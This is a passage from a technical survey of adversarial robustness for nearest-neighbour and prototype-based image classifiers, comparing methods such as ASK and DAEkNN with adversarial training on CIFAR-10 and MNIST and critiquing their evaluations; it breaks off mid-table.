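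For a fair comparison, the plain network should be tested on the same images and with the same range of attacks as the hybrid. The hybrid attack can be run on both, because an attacker can move a network's features towards a wrong class whether a vote or a linear layer comes next. The evaluator can also start the attack on each classifier from the images that fooled the other. It would help to include adversarially trained networks with several training budgets, so that one of them matches the hybrid's clean accuracy. If the hybrid can reject inputs, an attack should count as successful only when the wrong label also passes the credibility threshold, and clean images rejected at that threshold should count against the defence.

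## Training the network and the reference set for the neighbour vote

The hybrids described so far take a network trained for an ordinary output layer and store its features for unaltered images. Adversarial training for that layer protects the output, but the hidden layers used in the neighbour search can remain fragile. A defender can instead train the network against attacks on the vote, or change what the reference set contains. Researchers published a method of each kind in 2021, and several later methods use ideas from them.

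### A loss that follows the vote

Training needs a gradient, which a vote does not have. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, a different group from the one that solved 1-NN exactly, replace the vote with the Adversarial Soft k-Nearest Neighbor (ASK) loss. For an image whose true class is y, they compute it at a chosen layer in three steps:

1. Take K reference examples from every class.
2. Turn each example's feature distance d from the image into a similarity, −d/τ, and combine the similarities into one positive score S for each class. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in distance matters.
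3. Compute −log(S_y / sum of S over all classes).

The fraction acts as a smooth estimate of the chance that the vote is right. Wang and colleagues also use a version with cosine similarity.

In the attack, S is the exponential of the average similarity, whereas in training it is the sum of the exponentials of the similarities. Suppose K = 3 and τ = 0.1, the right-class examples are at distances 1, 1 and 4, and the examples of the only other class are all at 1.5. The three nearest neighbours vote two to one for the right class. The sum of exponentials gives the right class a probability of 0.99, because its two closest examples contribute almost all of its sum. The average gives it less than 0.01, because the distant example lowers its average similarity. The attack's version can therefore give a low probability to the class that wins the vote when that class has a few close examples and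 the rest are far away.

The loss also gives a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With C classes, the mutual information between an altered image and the right-class reference examples is at least log(C − 1) minus the loss, although the proof includes an approximation. For ten classes, log 9 is about 2.2, so training that reduces the loss to 0.2 raises the minimum to about 2.0. This argument supports the defence better than the attack, because an attacker who raises the loss lowers the guaranteed minimum but not necessarily the information itself.

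### Attacking hidden layers

The ASK attack runs PGD on this loss, using the K closest examples from each class. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against a neighbour vote on VGG16, a convolutional network with five blocks of layers. They had adversarially trained the network with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and ran the attack with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy under attack with five neighbours and Euclidean distance.

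| Blocks searched | Imitation layer (Li and colleagues) | Sitawarin and Wagner, March 2019 | ASK attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 56.55% | 54.45% | 32.21% |
| Fourth | 53.90% | 49.15% | 34.46% |
| Third and fourth | 57.15% | 54.65% | 39.26% |

The older attacks left at least 15 to 22 points too much accuracy, depending on the blocks.

Using more neighbours did not improve robustness. When the attacker and the classifier used the same K, accuracy under attack stayed between 40.2% and 40.8% for K = 15, 35, 55 and 75. Accuracy rose to 46.8% when the attacker assumed 15 neighbours and the classifier used 75, so testing with the wrong K would have made the larger vote look safer. Hiding which layer the classifier searched also gave little protection. Against a cosine search on the fourth block, attacking only the third block left 55.2% accuracy, but attacking both blocks left 37.1%, almost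 the same as the 36.7% from attacking only the fourth.

The ASK attack picks its reference examples once and keeps them as the image changes, a weakness that Sitawarin and Wagner had removed from their own attack in 2020. Wang and colleagues compared ASK only with the 2019 version of that attack. Their results on raw MNIST pixels suggest that ASK misses many adversarial examples. With five neighbours, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 76.4% at a budget of 40/255 and to 70.5% at 60/255. The larger budget allows changes of l2 length up to 28 × 60/255 ≈ 6.6, whereas the 2020 attack fooled a similar classifier with changes averaging 2.19. Those changes may exceed 60/255 at some pixels, so both results can be correct, but the true robust accuracy is probably well below 70.5%.

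### Training against the ASK attack

The ASK defence adds the loss to ordinary adversarial training:

minimise over θ the average of [cross-entropy on x₁ + λ · ASK loss on x₂]

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. Here x₁ is a copy of the training image altered to fool the output layer, and x₂ is a copy altered to raise the ASK loss. Setting λ = 0 gives standard adversarial training. Because the features change at every training step, searching the whole training set would take too much computation. The method instead draws its reference examples from a smaller batch that includes every class. Applying the ASK loss to the fourth block also protected the third, but applying it to the third did not protect the fourth.

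The next table compares three ways of training the CIFAR-10 network. One adds the soft nearest neighbour loss, which pulls images of the same class together. The votes use cosine similarity, and every attack has a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | With ASK loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASK attack, vote on third block | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| ASK attack, vote on fourth block | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
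| ASK attack, vote on both | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| 2019 attack, vote on both | 54.9% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD on the output layer, no vote | 31.7% | 30.9% | 40.4% |

Under the ASK attack, the ASK loss adds about five to eight points to the accuracy of the vote. Under the 2019 attack, it appears to add 17 points for the vote on both blocks, and the soft nearest neighbour loss appears to add nearly as much. The soft nearest neighbour loss adds only 0.9 points under the ASK attack.

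A defence trained on one loss may do unusually well against an attack that uses the same loss. The last row is a useful check because its attack does not use the ASK loss, and the network still gains almost nine points. The network improved without any neighbour vote, so much of the benefit lies in the features. However, the baseline is weak, because the adversarially trained network was trained for only half the test budget. When Wang and colleagues started from TRADES instead, the ASK loss raised accuracy for the vote on both blocks from 33.1% to 40.1%.

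Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the ASK-trained network's accuracy on the fourth block only from 43.6% to 42.9%, but more steps do not fix a poor choice of reference examples. The ASK attack was also not always the strongest. With the soft nearest neighbour loss, the imitation-layer attack reduced accuracy on the fourth block to 41.15%, compared with 41.7% for the ASK attack.

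### Neighbours during training only

A network can use neighbours in training and still classify with an ordinary output layer. In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) examined the features of an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples and found that an image's nearest wrong-class neighbours mostly came from one class, such as 8s for a 5. They reasoned that training should remove whatever an image's features share with those of its nearest wrong-class neighbour.

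For each altered image in a batch, their method finds the nearest example of another class. If z is the image's vector of logits and z* is the neighbour's, it replaces z with

z − λ (z · z* / ‖z‖²) z

and computes the classification loss from the result. It corrects the clean image in the same way.

This formula subtracts a multiple of z from z, which changes the vector's length but not its direction, so it does not remove the shared part. If z = (3, 4), z* = (5, 0) and λ = 1, the result is (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way as z. Removing the projection onto z* would give (0, 4). In the experiments λ was only 0.001, so for a close neighbour with similar logits the correction multiplies z by about 0.999.

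Singh and colleagues argue that it improves robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant L of the last layer. But multiplying all the logits by 0.999 shrinks both L and the gap m between the top two logits by the same factor, so the certificate m/(√2 L) stays the same.

The reported results are for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Squeeze training uses altered copies of images that lower the loss as well as copies that raise it.

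| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.78% | 51.30% | 47.63% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 52.76% | 49.37% |
| MART | 80.70% | 54.02% | 47.49% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 54.62% | 50.50% |
| Projection removal | 81.26% | 54.82% | 49.14% |

Projection removal has the highest accuracy under PGD, but it is less accurate than TRADES and squeeze training under AutoAttack. The same happened on a larger network, where its accuracy was 58.40% under PGD, compared with 57.73% for squeeze training, but 51.33% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.54%. Singh and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by its PGD accuracy, which may have raised the PGD figures. On CIFAR-100, however, projection removal had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 26.31%, compared with 25.61% for squeeze training.

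Such a small correction seems unlikely to explain these gains. Changing λ tenfold moved clean accuracy by about two points, even though the logits changed by at most about 1%. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain both that difference and the 0.20-point lead over squeeze training under PGD.

### Adversarial examples in the reference set

Three of the researchers behind ASK tried changing the stored examples instead. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, start with an adversarially trained network and build a second reference set from images that PGD has altered. Their method, DAEkNN, works as follows:

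1. Run PGD on the training images against the finished network.
2. Store the features of the altered copies with their original, correct labels.
3. For a new image, find its K nearest neighbours separately among the clean and the altered examples.
4. Give each class its share of the neighbours in each set, and add the two shares using weights that favour the closer set.

The weight for the altered set is

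e^(d_clean) / (e^(d_clean) + e^(d_altered))

where each d is the distance from the new image to its neighbours in that set. The clean set gets the remaining weight. If d_clean = 3 and d_altered = 2, the altered set has a weight of 0.73. Suppose that one of five clean neighbours and four of five altered neighbours have the right label, and all the others belong to a single wrong class. Equal weights would produce a tie, but these weights give the right class 0.64. With several layers, the method adds up the results from all of them.

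The weights depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten leaves an ordinary neighbour vote unchanged, but here it would increase the altered set's weight from 0.73 to 0.99995, so the clean set would have almost no influence.

An attack moves test images away from the clean training images, and Wang and colleagues hope that correctly labelled altered images will lie closer to the attacked ones. But Yang and colleagues had found that adding adversarial examples made 1-NN on the original inputs less robust on eight of nine datasets. If a network is easily fooled, its features may place an altered frog among the trucks, and storing it as a frog gives real trucks a neighbour of the wrong class. DAEkNN therefore needs features that keep attacked images close to their own class. Wang and colleagues altered the stored images by up to 8/255 for the adversarially trained network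 but by only 2/255 for an ordinary one.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, using features from the third and fourth blocks for the neighbour search. As in the ASK experiments, adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the attack used a budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56% | 31.62% |
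| Vote on ordinary features | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| The same, with altered examples | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| Vote on adversarially trained features | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| The same, with altered examples (DAEkNN) | 78.44% | 50.48% |

DAEkNN is almost 19 points more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network, but about seven points less accurate on clean images. Most of the gain comes from the vote. The second reference set adds 3.82 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 1.46 points. On MNIST, at a budget of 80/255 (about 0.31), DAEkNN's accuracy under attack was 68.26%, compared with 62.28% for the adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was half a point lower.

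### An attack on the discarded layer

The PGD attack in these tests took ten steps to increase the cross-entropy loss of the network's own output. DAEkNN discards that output and votes on earlier features, from the third and fourth blocks. The attack therefore targeted the adversarially trained network directly, but affected the vote only to the extent that input changes that made the last layer misclassify also altered those features.

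The ASK experiments give an idea of how much this matters. They used the same architecture, the same training and test budgets and a vote on the same two blocks. The networks also seem about equally robust, since accuracy under PGD on the output was 31.62% in one paper and 31.65% in the other. For the vote without altered examples, accuracy was 46.66% under PGD on the output and 39.26% under the ASK attack on the vote.

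The comparison is not exact, because details such as the number of neighbours and the stored examples may differ, but the gap of 7.4 points is nearly twice the gain from the second reference set. If DAEkNN lost the same amount under the ASK attack, its accuracy would be about 43%. It could lose more, because its altered reference images come from PGD on the network's output at 8/255, the same kind of attack and budget as in the test, and so show where that attack tends to move the features. An attacker who targets the vote can move the features elsewhere, including towards the altered images of other classes.

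The 3.82 points are therefore evidence that the second set helps against an attack it was built to imitate. It is still unknown whether the set helps against an attack on the combined vote, and Wang and colleagues left tests with more types of attack to future work.

### Storing one point per class

Some recent methods replace the stored images with one reference point per class. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, follow an image's features from layer to layer and compare this path with a central path for each class. Without adversarial training, their 20-layer ResNet had 82.77% accuracy on clean images and 44.17% under attack. An adversarially trained network had 77.64% and 52.94%. Accuracy of 44% without adversarial training would be surprising under an adaptive attack, because Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack had reduced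 the accuracy of a vote on ordinary CIFAR-10 features to almost zero.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* stores each prototype as an image. It starts from one random training image per class and, with the network frozen, adjusts the pixels until the image's features are useful for classification. Training the network to limit how much it stretches distances between inputs raised the mean change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on MNIST from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the mean was 0.194 with or without this training, and the trained network still exceeded the intended limit on 95% of the random changes used to check it. Enforcing the limit ten times as strongly reduced violations to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

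The same paper reports a mistake that made early results look much too good. The attack tried to raise a loss that included the penalty for stretching, although that penalty is not used to choose a label. This pulled the search away from changes that would fool the classifier.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that Euclidean distance is itself more robust than an output layer. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the angle between a feature vector and the weights of its own class averages 67 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for other classes. Most class scores are therefore close to zero, so a small change in the features can alter them by a large percentage, while distances change by a smaller percentage. But the label depends on the gaps between scores. If the top score is 10, another score can rise elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11, without changing the label.

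With one fixed prototype w per class, the distance rule is in fact a type of output layer. For features z,

‖z − w‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z · w + ‖w‖²

and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. The closest prototype is therefore the one with the largest value of 2 z · w − ‖w‖², which a linear layer can compute exactly. Training prototypes may put the boundaries in better places, but on fixed features the distance formula adds no robustness of its own. A different result under attack can also come from the loss that the attacker uses. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* used a different loss to attack its prototypes from the one it used for its linear layers, so part of the prototypes' lead may be due to the attack.

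Wang found that distance alone reduced one robust network's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 58.3% to 55.1%. His full method, hybrid prototype mixing, uses two prototypes for each class. One is a running average of training features, and the other is the average of the features in the current test batch that the ordinary output layer assigns to that class. A small trained layer mixes the two, and the image takes the label of the closest mixed prototype.

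Adding the method to four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks raised their robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 to 5.6 points and lowered their clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points. For the strongest network, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

An image's label now depends on the other images in its batch. If an image arrives alone, the batch prototype for its predicted class is its own feature vector, and the other classes have no batch prototype. The batch prototypes also change abruptly whenever the output layer's predicted class for an image changes, which disrupts gradient attacks. Wang recognised this problem and attacked two substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of his own classifier, then ran a black-box attack on the real classifier.

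That is a more careful test than DAEkNN received, but he defines the final score as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. If two attacks each break 30% of the images and no image is broken by both, the lowest accuracy is 70%, but only 40% of the images survive both attacks. Gains of about two points could disappear if only images that survive every attack were counted as correct, especially for a defence whose gradients make each attack less reliable.

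## Comparison with adversarial training

Several hybrids looked strong partly because their baselines were weak. The training method ASK, for example, started from a network adversarially trained with only half the perturbation budget used in testing. In a fair comparison, both classifiers use the same network and training images and face equally strong attacks under the same norm and budget. A difference in any of these can change robust accuracy by as much as a neighbour vote appears to add.

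### Matching the network, the data and the attack

The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how much the network and its training images affect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. One training method with a million generated images gave 56.7% on an 18-layer network and 64.6% on a much larger 106-layer network. Another method gave 57.1% on a 70-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.9% with extra images.

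Accuracy depends even more on the perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained network kept 47.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255.

The top leaderboard entries are therefore the wrong comparison for most hybrids. ASK's best CIFAR-10 result was 45.9%, on a mid-sized network trained without extra images. An 18-layer ResNet, also trained without extra images, is a closer match and has 52.5% robust accuracy and 85.7% clean accuracy. Even this comparison is loose, because the architectures, training budgets and attacks differ.

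Attack strength is the hardest condition to match in a comparison when one classifier has an unusual component. RobustBench lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Three entries add a component to an adversarially trained network that has its own entry. One adds a neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation, and the other two add versions of MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of features from their averages.

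| Added part | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse, 94-layer network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, 70-layer network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |

In all three cases, the added part appeared to help under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack left the network with lower accuracy than it had without the part. For the neural ODE block, the stronger test added images made to fool the original network. The comparison is slightly biased against the added parts, since they were tested against more attacks than the original networks were.

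A neighbour vote is also added to a network that has already been trained. Sitawarin and Wagner's hybrid lost its lead over adversarial training in the same way when it was re-tested on MNIST in 2020.

### Why a mean norm is not an accuracy

Papers on hybrids often report the mean perturbation norm, whereas leaderboards report accuracy at a fixed budget. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. Suppose it takes a change of length 0.6 to fool classifier A on any image. Its mean norm is 0.6, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 100%. Suppose it takes a change of 0.1 to fool classifier B on 60% of images and a change of 3 on the other 40%. Its mean norm is 1.26, more than twice as high, but its robust accuracy at 0.5 is 40%.

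The mean change needed to cause a misclassification limits how many images can withstand attacks at large budgets. If the mean is 2, at most a quarter of the images can need a change of 8 or more, because that quarter alone would account for the whole mean. This rule, known as Markov's inequality, sets no limit at budgets below the mean.

The two measures also differ in how they handle images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy counts them as failures, while a mean norm usually leaves them out, so a classifier can have a high mean norm and poor clean accuracy.

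The two defences can be compared more directly by their accuracy at the same l2 budget. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 hybrid, which used adversarially trained features, had 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of l2 length up to 0.5. The best l2 entry in the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench has 85.0% at the same budget. The hybrid was tested with a weaker attack, so its true accuracy may be even lower. But it used a 20-layer network, and the RobustBench model is much larger, so the gap does not show that the nearest-neighbour vote reduced accuracy.

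### The best adversarially trained networks

These are the leading CIFAR-10 results, with each robust accuracy taken from the best known attack:

| Budget | Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 93.1% | 71.6% |
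| l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.5% | 85.0% |

The l-infinity ranking is from April 2026. Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* in July that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so no later network has displaced these on the leaderboard. Progress had been fast until 2024. The leading entry in 2019, which also used extra images, had 59.5% robust accuracy at the l-infinity budget.

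Some reported figures are higher. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust method under both budgets, with 75.3% for l-infinity and 87.3% for l2, but those are AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues rank it second under both. The reported figure for Wang's 2026 prototype method is 76.4% at the l-infinity budget, but on a more lenient score than AutoAttack's.

Judging by their titles and architectures, none of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard uses nearest-neighbour search. The most similar methods arrange a network's features by class during training, and their robust accuracy varies widely. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* has 47.4%, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* has 0.3%, and *ClusTR*, which trains by clustering, has 0.0%.

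RobustBench does not normally accept classifiers with zero gradients, so a majority vote would not qualify, and the absence of hybrids is not evidence that they failed the test. Such classifiers are also hard to test. One entry uses k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and so, like a vote, changes abruptly when one value overtakes another. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.4% under further attacks. A hybrid would need its own adaptive evaluation, and nobody appears to have published one at the standard perturbation budgets on a network as strong as those at the top of the leaderboard.

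### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

Sitawarin and Wagner proposed the neighbour vote partly as a way around a conflict between accuracy and robustness. TRADES splits robust error into natural error (mistakes made without an attack) and boundary error (correct labels that an attack can flip). For three RobustBench entries at 8/255, the split looks like this:

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
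|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

TRADES greatly reduced boundary error but tripled natural error. The 2024 network, which is larger and was trained on 300 million generated images, has less of both. Robust error is the sum of natural and boundary error for every classifier, but this alone does not imply that reducing one must increase the other.

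Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the data. Zhang, Peng and Yang trace the conflict to narrow regions, of width h, within which the more likely label changes. A classifier can give the whole region one label, which lowers accuracy, or follow the change, which leaves inputs near the boundary open to an attack of size r. If the probability of the label changes at a steady rate, using one label adds about h² to the error and following the change adds about r, ignoring constants.

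With r = 0.01, ignoring a region 0.05 wide adds 0.0025 to the robust error and following it adds 0.01, so a robust classifier should ignore it. It should follow a region 0.2 wide, because ignoring that region would add 0.04, more than following it would. The best classifier for unaltered inputs follows both regions, so a robust classifier is less accurate on fine detail, even with unlimited data.

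This argument holds only if there is a region where either label is possible. Other theoretical results also depend on the data distribution. According to Zhang, Peng and Yang, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a distribution on which any classifier with high clean accuracy has low robust accuracy, while Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) found that this conflict can weaken when the data vary in only a few underlying ways.

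### How far apart the image classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets, because images of different classes are far enough apart. The smallest l-infinity distance between training images of different classes is about 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on MNIST. Two images cannot be altered into the same image if each changes by less than half the distance between them. Half the smallest distance is about 0.105 on CIFAR-10, where attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031, and 0.37 on MNIST, where the usual limit is 0.3.

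Some classifier can therefore label all of these images correctly and keep each label under every permitted change. A 1-NN search with l-infinity distance does this for its own stored images. On this view, robust networks lose accuracy because training either fails to make them smooth enough around the data or does not generalise well to new images.

The measurement does not show that training on 50,000 images can produce such a classifier. A 1-NN classifier on pixels labels its training images correctly because each image is its own nearest neighbour, yet it gets many new CIFAR-10 images wrong. A gap between samples also does not prove a gap between the classes themselves, because adding images can only shrink the smallest distance or leave it unchanged, and a larger collection may contain much closer pairs from different classes.

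The result also doesn't apply to other norms. Two images whose largest difference is 0.21 could differ in just one value, making them only 0.21 apart in l2 as well. The l-infinity measurement therefore provides no guarantee at the l2 budget of 0.5.

The leaderboard gives some support to the idea that clean and robust accuracy conflict largely because data is limited. Extra images raised the 70-layer network's robust accuracy by 8.7 points and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. If the two goals were directly opposed, more data should not have improved both by so much.

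The cost has not disappeared, however. RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.8% clean accuracy. Three adversarially trained networks with the same architecture show what it costs to become more robust:

| Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| 20 million (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*) | 92.4% | 67.3% |
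| 20 million (*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*) | 92.2% | 67.7% |

Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points at 8/255 and 3.5 points at the l2 budget of 0.5. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average loss was 17.5 points, so networks that lose little accuracy on CIFAR-10 may lose more on harder tasks.

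The 2024 results weaken one of the original motives for hybrids, which was to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. The adversarially trained network in Sitawarin and Wagner's CIFAR-10 comparison had 80.5% clean accuracy, whereas a larger network trained on more data now reaches 93.7% using its output layer. A nearest-neighbour vote could still improve on that, but there is much less lost accuracy to recover.

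### 1-NN on pixels against TRADES

Hagai and Weiss offer the most direct comparison of a neighbour search with adversarial training, although their search runs on raw pixels and is not a hybrid. The table gives averages over their 45 two-class CIFAR-10 problems. The networks are 18-layer ResNets. For the tuned version of TRADES, they tried 600 settings on each problem and kept the one with the highest l-infinity robust accuracy.

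| Classifier | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN on pixels | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, tuned | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| TRADES, trained on both norms | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 74.3% | 53.2% | 36.0% |

Tuned TRADES is far more accurate on clean images and more robust to the changes it trained on, but 1-NN is more robust to the l2 changes. Hagai and Weiss average the two robust accuracies, which gives 55.8% for 1-NN and 50.6% for tuned TRADES. On this average, 1-NN is better than or comparable to tuned TRADES in 36 of the 45 problems.

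The average has no clear meaning as a measure of security. The l2 budget of 1.74 covers every change within the l-infinity budget, so an attacker allowed either budget can do no more than one allowed only the l2 budget. The relevant accuracies are therefore those under the l2 attack, 53.0% and 27.9%.

At the l2 budget, 1-NN and tuned TRADES both have poor robust accuracy for a two-class problem. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean accuracy, and no attack can lower it. 1-NN is three points better than this constant classifier, and tuned TRADES is 22 points worse. The result is therefore stronger evidence against TRADES at that budget than for 1-NN.

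Some of the other rows are odd. Ordinary training with early stopping has higher l2 robust accuracy than any version of TRADES. The fully trained ordinary networks kept 32.5% accuracy at 8/255, whereas the ordinary ten-class network on RobustBench keeps 0.0%. Some of the two-class networks may have given nearly every image the same label, or the attack may have missed changes that would have caused errors. Hagai and Weiss mainly used one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. A stronger attack could only lower the networks' figures, so it would not raise those for TRADES.

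### Robustness to changes outside the training budget

Hagai and Weiss describe the l2 changes as only slightly different from those used in TRADES training. They checked by eye that changes within the l2 budget do not alter the class of a CIFAR-10 image. A pretrained TRADES network with ten classes had over 54% robust accuracy within the l-infinity budget but less than 5% within this l2 budget.

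"Slightly different" understates the difference, since the radius of 1.74 is about three and a half times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who changes only an 8 × 8 patch, one-sixteenth of the image, can move each value there by 32/255, four times the limit in training. The attacker can also turn a single black pixel white, because changing its red, green and blue values from 0 to 1 has an l2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. Such changes may still look minor to a person, so it is reasonable to want robustness to them. But TRADES was trained on examples that never moved any value by more than 8/255, which gives no reason to expect that robustness from it.

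A fairer test would compare 1-NN with a network trained and tuned for l2 changes. Hagai and Weiss trained TRADES on both l2 and l-infinity changes, but this raised l2 robust accuracy by less than a percentage point. On MNIST, the same procedure lowered l-infinity robust accuracy from 97.1% to 5.8%. Learning a second kind of change might reduce robustness to the first, but a drop this large suggests that the training failed. These results are therefore weak evidence of what training on both norms can achieve.

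Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 pretrained l-infinity networks from RobustBench. 1-NN had higher l2 robust accuracy than almost all of them, even though some were trained on millions of extra images. The networks were still more robust than 1-NN to l-infinity changes on test images. The result confirms that l-infinity training gives poor protection at this l2 budget. This conclusion does not depend on how the robustness of 1-NN was calculated.

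The same weakness appears outside deliberate attacks. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on a thousand CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three networks adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog was an unusually bad case, and they report that adversarial training helps on average across the test set's many kinds of corruption.

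Testing on only one extra norm is also a narrow check. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test of ten l-infinity networks from RobustBench at five l2 budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, five l-infinity budgets and four l1 budgets, where the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Plotting 1-NN's accuracy over a similar range of l2 budgets would show whether it leads at all of them or only at large ones. At very small budgets, 1-NN is bound to trail a network with 92.7% clean accuracy because its own clean accuracy is 75.1%.

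A hybrid need not behave like 1-NN on pixels, because it measures distances between features, and l-infinity training may leave those features sensitive to l2 changes. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner's hybrid was much less robust to l2 changes with l-infinity-trained features than with l2-trained ones.

### A conflict in the MNIST figures

The MNIST results look much better for 1-NN. Over the 45 pairs of digits, Hagai and Weiss report these averages:

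| Classifier | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 0.3 | l2, 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN on pixels | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| TRADES, tuned | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |

The l2 budget of 8.4 is very large. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that length can turn 70 white pixels black, since √70 ≈ 8.37. An attacker could therefore erase a thin 1 drawn with 60 white pixels. No classifier should be expected to keep its label under such a change. Hagai and Weiss describe a visual check of the budget only for CIFAR-10.

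The 85.4% figure for 1-NN is hard to believe. To check their 2020 attack, Sitawarin and Wagner used an exact mean of 2.48 for the length of the smallest change that fools 1-NN on images of 3 and 5. By Markov's inequality, at most 2.48/8.4, or 29.5%, of those images could withstand every change of length up to 8.4.

The two experiments differ. Sitawarin and Wagner stored only 1,000 images of each digit, and 3 and 5 are easy to confuse. A result for one difficult pair cannot disprove an average over 45 pairs, because the other pairs could be much more robust.

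The table's figures are also inconsistent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.3 gives an l2 length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The l2 budget therefore includes every change that the l-infinity budget allows, and any image that is robust under the l2 budget must also be robust under the l-infinity budget. For the same images, l-infinity robust accuracy cannot be lower than l2 robust accuracy, but the table gives 79.4% for l-infinity and 85.4% for l2. Hagai and Weiss used 100 test images per pair, or 4,500 in total. Even if they drew different images for each norm, a six-point gap over that many images is very unlikely to be due to chance.

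Different pixel scaling could explain the conflict with the 3-versus-5 result. Many programs divide MNIST values by their standard deviation, about 0.31, so a change of 8.4 on that scale is about 2.6 on the original one. But scaling alone cannot explain which of the two figures is larger, because it would affect both budgets equally.

The method of calculation might explain it. Hagai and Weiss state that robust accuracy can be computed exactly for 1-NN, but the theorem they prove is the half-margin bound, which gives only a lower limit. Using that bound for both norms would give the same figure twice, so they must have calculated at least one of the figures another way. The paper doesn't specify the calculation or the pixel scaling, and the README that Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, lists for the paper's code contains only the title.

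The conflict is unresolved, so the MNIST figures cannot support a claim about the robustness of 1-NN. The CIFAR-10 figures, 58.8% for l-infinity and 53.0% for l2, are in a possible order, but they came from the same undocumented procedure and need an independent check.

### Training, storage and new data

1-NN is far cheaper to set up than adversarial training. Hagai and Weiss timed both on one graphics card for a two-class CIFAR-10 problem:

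| Classifier | Training | Prediction per image |
|---|---|---|
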